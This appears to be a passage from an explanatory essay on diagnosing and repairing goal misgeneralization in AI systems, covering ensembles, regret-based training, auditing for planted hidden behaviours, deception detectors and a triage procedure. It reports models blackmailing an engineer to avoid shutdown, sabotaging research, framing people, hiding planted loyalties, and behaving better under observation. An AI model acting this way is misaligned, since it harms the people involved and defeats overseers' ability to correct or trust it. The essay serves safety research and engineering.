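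Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring for goal misgeneralization during deployment, but point out that someone who detects it must still work out how to change or retrain the model. If the system behaves better when there are signs of observation, a visible monitor may itself suppress the unwanted behaviour. This is useful as long as nobody later switches the monitor off because it has found no problems.

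### Handing control to a person

An engineer can also train several policies that all do well on the training data, and call in a person wherever they disagree. A lander that responds to colour and one that responds to flags will agree at every red pad and diverge at the first blue one. Nobody needs to know why either of them flies where it does. (Drawing many samples from a single policy is no substitute, since averaging them lowers the variance but not the bias.)

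Shah and colleagues note that a system that acts only when its policies agree unanimously may be far too cautious. If ten policies each err independently in 5 per cent of situations, at least one errs in about 40 per cent. A weighted average avoids this, but they note that the result can depend heavily on weights chosen in advance. The method also fails if every policy learned the same easy cue, because the policies never disagree.

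Armstrong and colleagues applied a version of this idea to CoinRun. Their agent explored, without reward, 50 levels in which the coin had been moved. Their algorithm then produced two reward functions that fitted the training data, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. An agent that maximized the average of the two got the coin in 65.42 per cent of new levels, compared with 59.13 per cent for the ordinary agent. When a person used a picture for each function to pick the right one, the rate rose to 71.70 per cent. The person needed to know which outcome was wanted, but didn't need to explain why the ordinary agent had run past the coin.

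Asking for help works less well if the agent has to decide when to ask. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a second agent for help when it was unsure which move to make. They had trained the second agent on levels where the coin had been moved. The help always improved the first agent's results, but that agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some requests came early enough to be useful.

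To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers to decide when the agent should get help, this time using the test levels. A controller that saw the screen called for help in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A controller that saw only the agent's internal representation of the screen called for help in 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin and 13.4 per cent without it, mostly near ledges. The researchers suspect that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin, which would mean the agent can't detect that the coin is in an odd place. An engineer should therefore base the decision to call a person on something outside the agent, such as a separate detector or a fixed schedule.

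### More varied training

Varied training can correct a mistaken belief or a wrong goal, because the reward changes whichever part of the policy produced the bad result. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 per cent of training levels made a large difference. However, it is hard to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues doubt that anyone can anticipate all the relevant kinds of diversity before deployment, since designers often fail to do so even for image classifiers.

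Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the search for useful variety part of the training. Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed mix of situations. Suppose a mouse always goes to the top left corner of a maze, and the cheese is there in 99 per cent of mazes. If it scores 1 for finding the cheese and 0 otherwise, its average is 0.99, and fixing the rare failures would add only 0.01. *Minimax expected regret* replaces the average with the worst case. Its two parts work against each other:

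1. An adversary chooses the situations in which the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable score.
2. The policy trains on those situations until its shortfall there is small.

The mouse's shortfall is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy comes within a small margin ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, it also comes within ε of the best possible score in deployment. This holds for any mix of the situations available to the adversary, as long as the policy can observe which situation it is in.

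Practical methods only approximate this. The simpler of the study's two methods stores the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trains on them. The other, ACCEL, also edits the stored mazes to make similar ones. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training produced agents that ignored it elsewhere until about 10 per cent of the training mazes had cheese outside the corner. The regret-based methods succeeded when 1 per cent of the mazes did.

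ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. It estimated regret by comparing the agent's latest score on a level with the best score from any earlier attempt. On levels with few chests, the agent seldom did well by chance, so the best earlier score was too low and ACCEL underestimated the regret. When the researchers calculated the true best score instead, ACCEL worked at every non-zero share of these levels they tried, down to 1 in 100,000. When the training mix contained none, it succeeded only if its edits could create them.

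The theorem assumes nothing about the policy's internal aims or beliefs, so an engineer can use the method without settling the cause. However, the method requires a reliable reward in the unusual situations and a way to train in them. It also can't help a policy that lacks the information to do better. If the cheese were invisible to the mouse, the adversary would keep choosing mazes that the mouse could not learn from. Regret that stays high after long training on the right mazes is therefore a hint that an ability is missing.

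Retraining an agent may not remove what it learned first. Brown and Young found that agents trained to reach one object and then another still favoured features of the first, even when the second object did not share them. If the two objects did share a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new ones. An engineer who retrains the lander with more prominent flags but keeps the pads red may therefore teach it little about flags. It would be better to vary the pad colours, preferably from the start of training.

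### Fixing the test and missing the problem

The most tempting extra training uses cases just like the one that failed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's attempt to do this with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. In fictional workplace scenarios, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of such behaviour across the three kinds of test.

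| Additional training data | Size in tokens (pieces of text) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

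The models trained on the last two sets did equally well on these tests, but the one trained on advice did better on a separate automated audit of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose production training included dilemmas of this kind, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

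A neutral statement about blackmail would have recorded a success. Its persistence clause covers only the conditions on the tester's list, so a model trained on those conditions could do well on them without improving elsewhere. The tester needs to withhold some conditions from whoever trains the model and also check for other unwanted outcomes.

Kutasov and colleagues looked for a cause in training rather than in the model's goals or abilities. They considered whether the safety training had rewarded the behaviour, other training had led to it, or the safety training had left a gap. They settled mainly on the gap, since the safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat and contained no tasks in which the model used tools on its own. They think that in such tasks the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including stories about badly behaved AI. One piece of evidence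 is that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers tested several remedies based on this hypothesis. In one experiment, they cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent by training on stories of AI behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act. Adding unused tools and more varied instructions to chat-based training also helped a little. The researchers warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations, and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Still, an engineer can investigate where a behaviour came from without first deciding whether it reflects a wrong goal or a missing ability.

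### More ability and clearer instructions

Better perception is the obvious remedy for a system that can't recognise what it is supposed to reach. If the system has the wrong goal instead, a new sensor is at best a waste of money. At worst, the system reaches the unwanted outcome more often, as the lander would with a camera that can pick out red in dim light. The estimator in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* is an exception because it reduces both kinds of failure by rejecting unreachable targets.

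Before building a sensor, an engineer can supply the missing information by hand. If the lander flies to the blue pad when a person marks it on the map, a sensor that provides the same information is probably worth building. This test takes one trial and is easy to undo.

Clarifying the instructions takes even less effort, and it works if the system misread the old ones. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether models that avoided being shut down had merely misread ambiguous instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* reported that clearer wording ended the behaviour in its tests. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reported related experiments in which clearer wording did not always end it. Success with new wording doesn't settle the cause, because a system with a different goal might also obey an explicit order, then behave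 as before wherever the order doesn't apply. The engineer should test the new wording on related outcomes that it doesn't mention.

### Two problems under one name

Deciding that the goal is wrong may still not be enough to choose a remedy. Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023) that the word "misgeneralization" covers two different problems. He imagines two AI systems that seem to make people happy during training by telling jokes and buying flowers.

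The first system has a goal close to happiness, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough, it locks people in cells and drugs them with opiates. The second had a mixture of goals unrelated to happiness, such as acquiring energy and memory, which happened to balance out as helpful behaviour in training. With more power, the balance changes and it mostly pursues those goals instead of helping.

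Soares says the solutions are "pretty different". Developers have to make the first system's concept match theirs even in extreme cases, whereas they have to get the second system to care about one particular concept at all. He worries that people who merge the two problems will dismiss both as a lack of skill, because a smarter AI would know what we mean by "happy". It probably would, but it could have an accurate concept of happiness and still pursue something else.

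The replies disagreed more about the word than about the danger. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, used "generalization" as a neutral description of an agent that gets rewards in some situations and then acts in others. In his usage, "mis" means only that the programmer wanted something different. One commenter preferred "malgeneralization", because "mis" suggests that there is a naturally correct way to generalize, but worried that people would take "mal" to mean "malicious". Another defended the existing term, saying that it refers only to the behavioural objective, whatever is going on inside the system.

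One commenter saw a system with one clean wrong goal as a special case of a system with many fragmentary desires. Both have a wrong goal and developers have to instil the right one, so the commenter found no useful distinction between them. This may be right in theory, but the distinction matters to an engineer, who has something specific to correct only if the fault is a single concept.

A co-author of the CoinRun paper classified the first system as a case of misspecification. If training rewards making people happy and counts drugged people as happy, the system still earns a high reward. Only the second system has misgeneralized. An engineer can check this without examining the system, by working out how the training reward would score the unwanted outcome. If the score is high, more varied training with the same reward will reinforce the behaviour, so the reward has to change first.

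### Searching for a stored objective

If the fault lies in the goal, an engineer might hope to find the goal inside the network and correct it. In the discussion of the lander, Barnett warned that a tool for finding an explicit objective would fail on agents that merely switch between rules, especially if the rules are nested and repeat inside a larger loop. Hubinger replied that a fixed switch between simple objectives is still readable, because an investigator only has to understand what triggers each one. He said the harder task is interpreting the optimization. He was more concerned about agents whose search changes their own objective and then serves the new one, and so on through many layers. He thought humans seem to work this way, so AI systems might too.

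Even a successful search can mislead investigators. The mistaken lander, one of the three with identical records, has exactly the target its designers intended, but its map is wrong. Investigators who found that target might clear the lander for use.

The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, though this is a hard test because many arrangements of weights can do the same job. The map that Arghal and colleagues decoded from a language model's internal activity included the goal's approximate position, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. But these researchers knew what to look for because they had set the goal themselves, whereas someone investigating an unexplained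 failure would not know.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools for investigating failures of that kind. They trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the target model. The best additional tool, which had a helper model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent.

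Tools that examined or altered the network's internal activity did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had been trained on documents about the behaviour and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They made little difference on models trained on example conversations. The researchers had planted these behaviours, and ones that arise by accident may be easier or harder to find. Still, an engineer with a limited budget should probably try many varied prompts before looking for a stored objective.

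### Methods that target deception

Shah and colleagues expect the worst failures to come from models that trick people into thinking they are doing what was asked. Such a model must in some sense know that its actions are unwanted, or it would have no reason to hide them. Developers could look for that knowledge in the model's internal computation and penalize the deception. They could also use other models to expose it, for example in a debate where each model earns reward for credibly pointing out flaws in the other's behaviour.

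These methods look for deception, so they find nothing in a system that is merely mistaken. If the engineer wrongly suspects deception, the detector will flag nothing, which may be mistaken for evidence that the system is safe, and the lander will still fly into the crater. If the suspicion is right, training against the detector may produce a model that deceives the detector too, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

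A deception detector is hard to test without first settling the cause of some failures. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, the test needs clear examples of models being honest and being deceptive. A false answer isn't enough to show deception, since the model may be mistaken. Telling a model to play a deceptive character doesn't clearly produce an example either, because the model may just be following instructions.

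### When to act and when to investigate

Trying a quick repair is sometimes better than first finding the cause. Suppose a lander's fault is equally likely to be in its map or in its planner's target. Correcting the map takes two days, replacing the target takes ten, and each repair works only if that part is at fault. A trial that tells the two faults apart takes one day. Correcting the map first takes seven days on average, and so does running the trial first. The trial is clearly worth running only if a failed repair would do damage, such as losing a spacecraft.

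An engineer with a neutral statement and no agreed cause could proceed as follows:

1. Limit where the system acts and monitor for the outcome. Keep both in place during the remaining steps.
2. Check how the training reward scores the outcome, and correct the reward if the score is high.
3. Act on the neutral statement alone if the harm is reversible, the monitor can catch it in time, and the system has failed to get around the limits in tests. Train on more varied situations or add a rule for calling a person, then repeat the trials with conditions that nobody used in training.
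4. Find out the cause first if any of these signs is present:
   - The proposed repair would give the system more ability, information or access.
   - The system finds new routes to the outcome when a tester blocks the usual one.
   - The outcome is much rarer when there are signs of training or observation.
   - An earlier repair improved its own test but not the held-out ones.
5. To investigate, choose a trial for which the two explanations predict different results, such as giving the system a correction it has reason to trust. If no such trial is available and the outcome would be irreversible, keep the system out of use in the conditions where it occurs.
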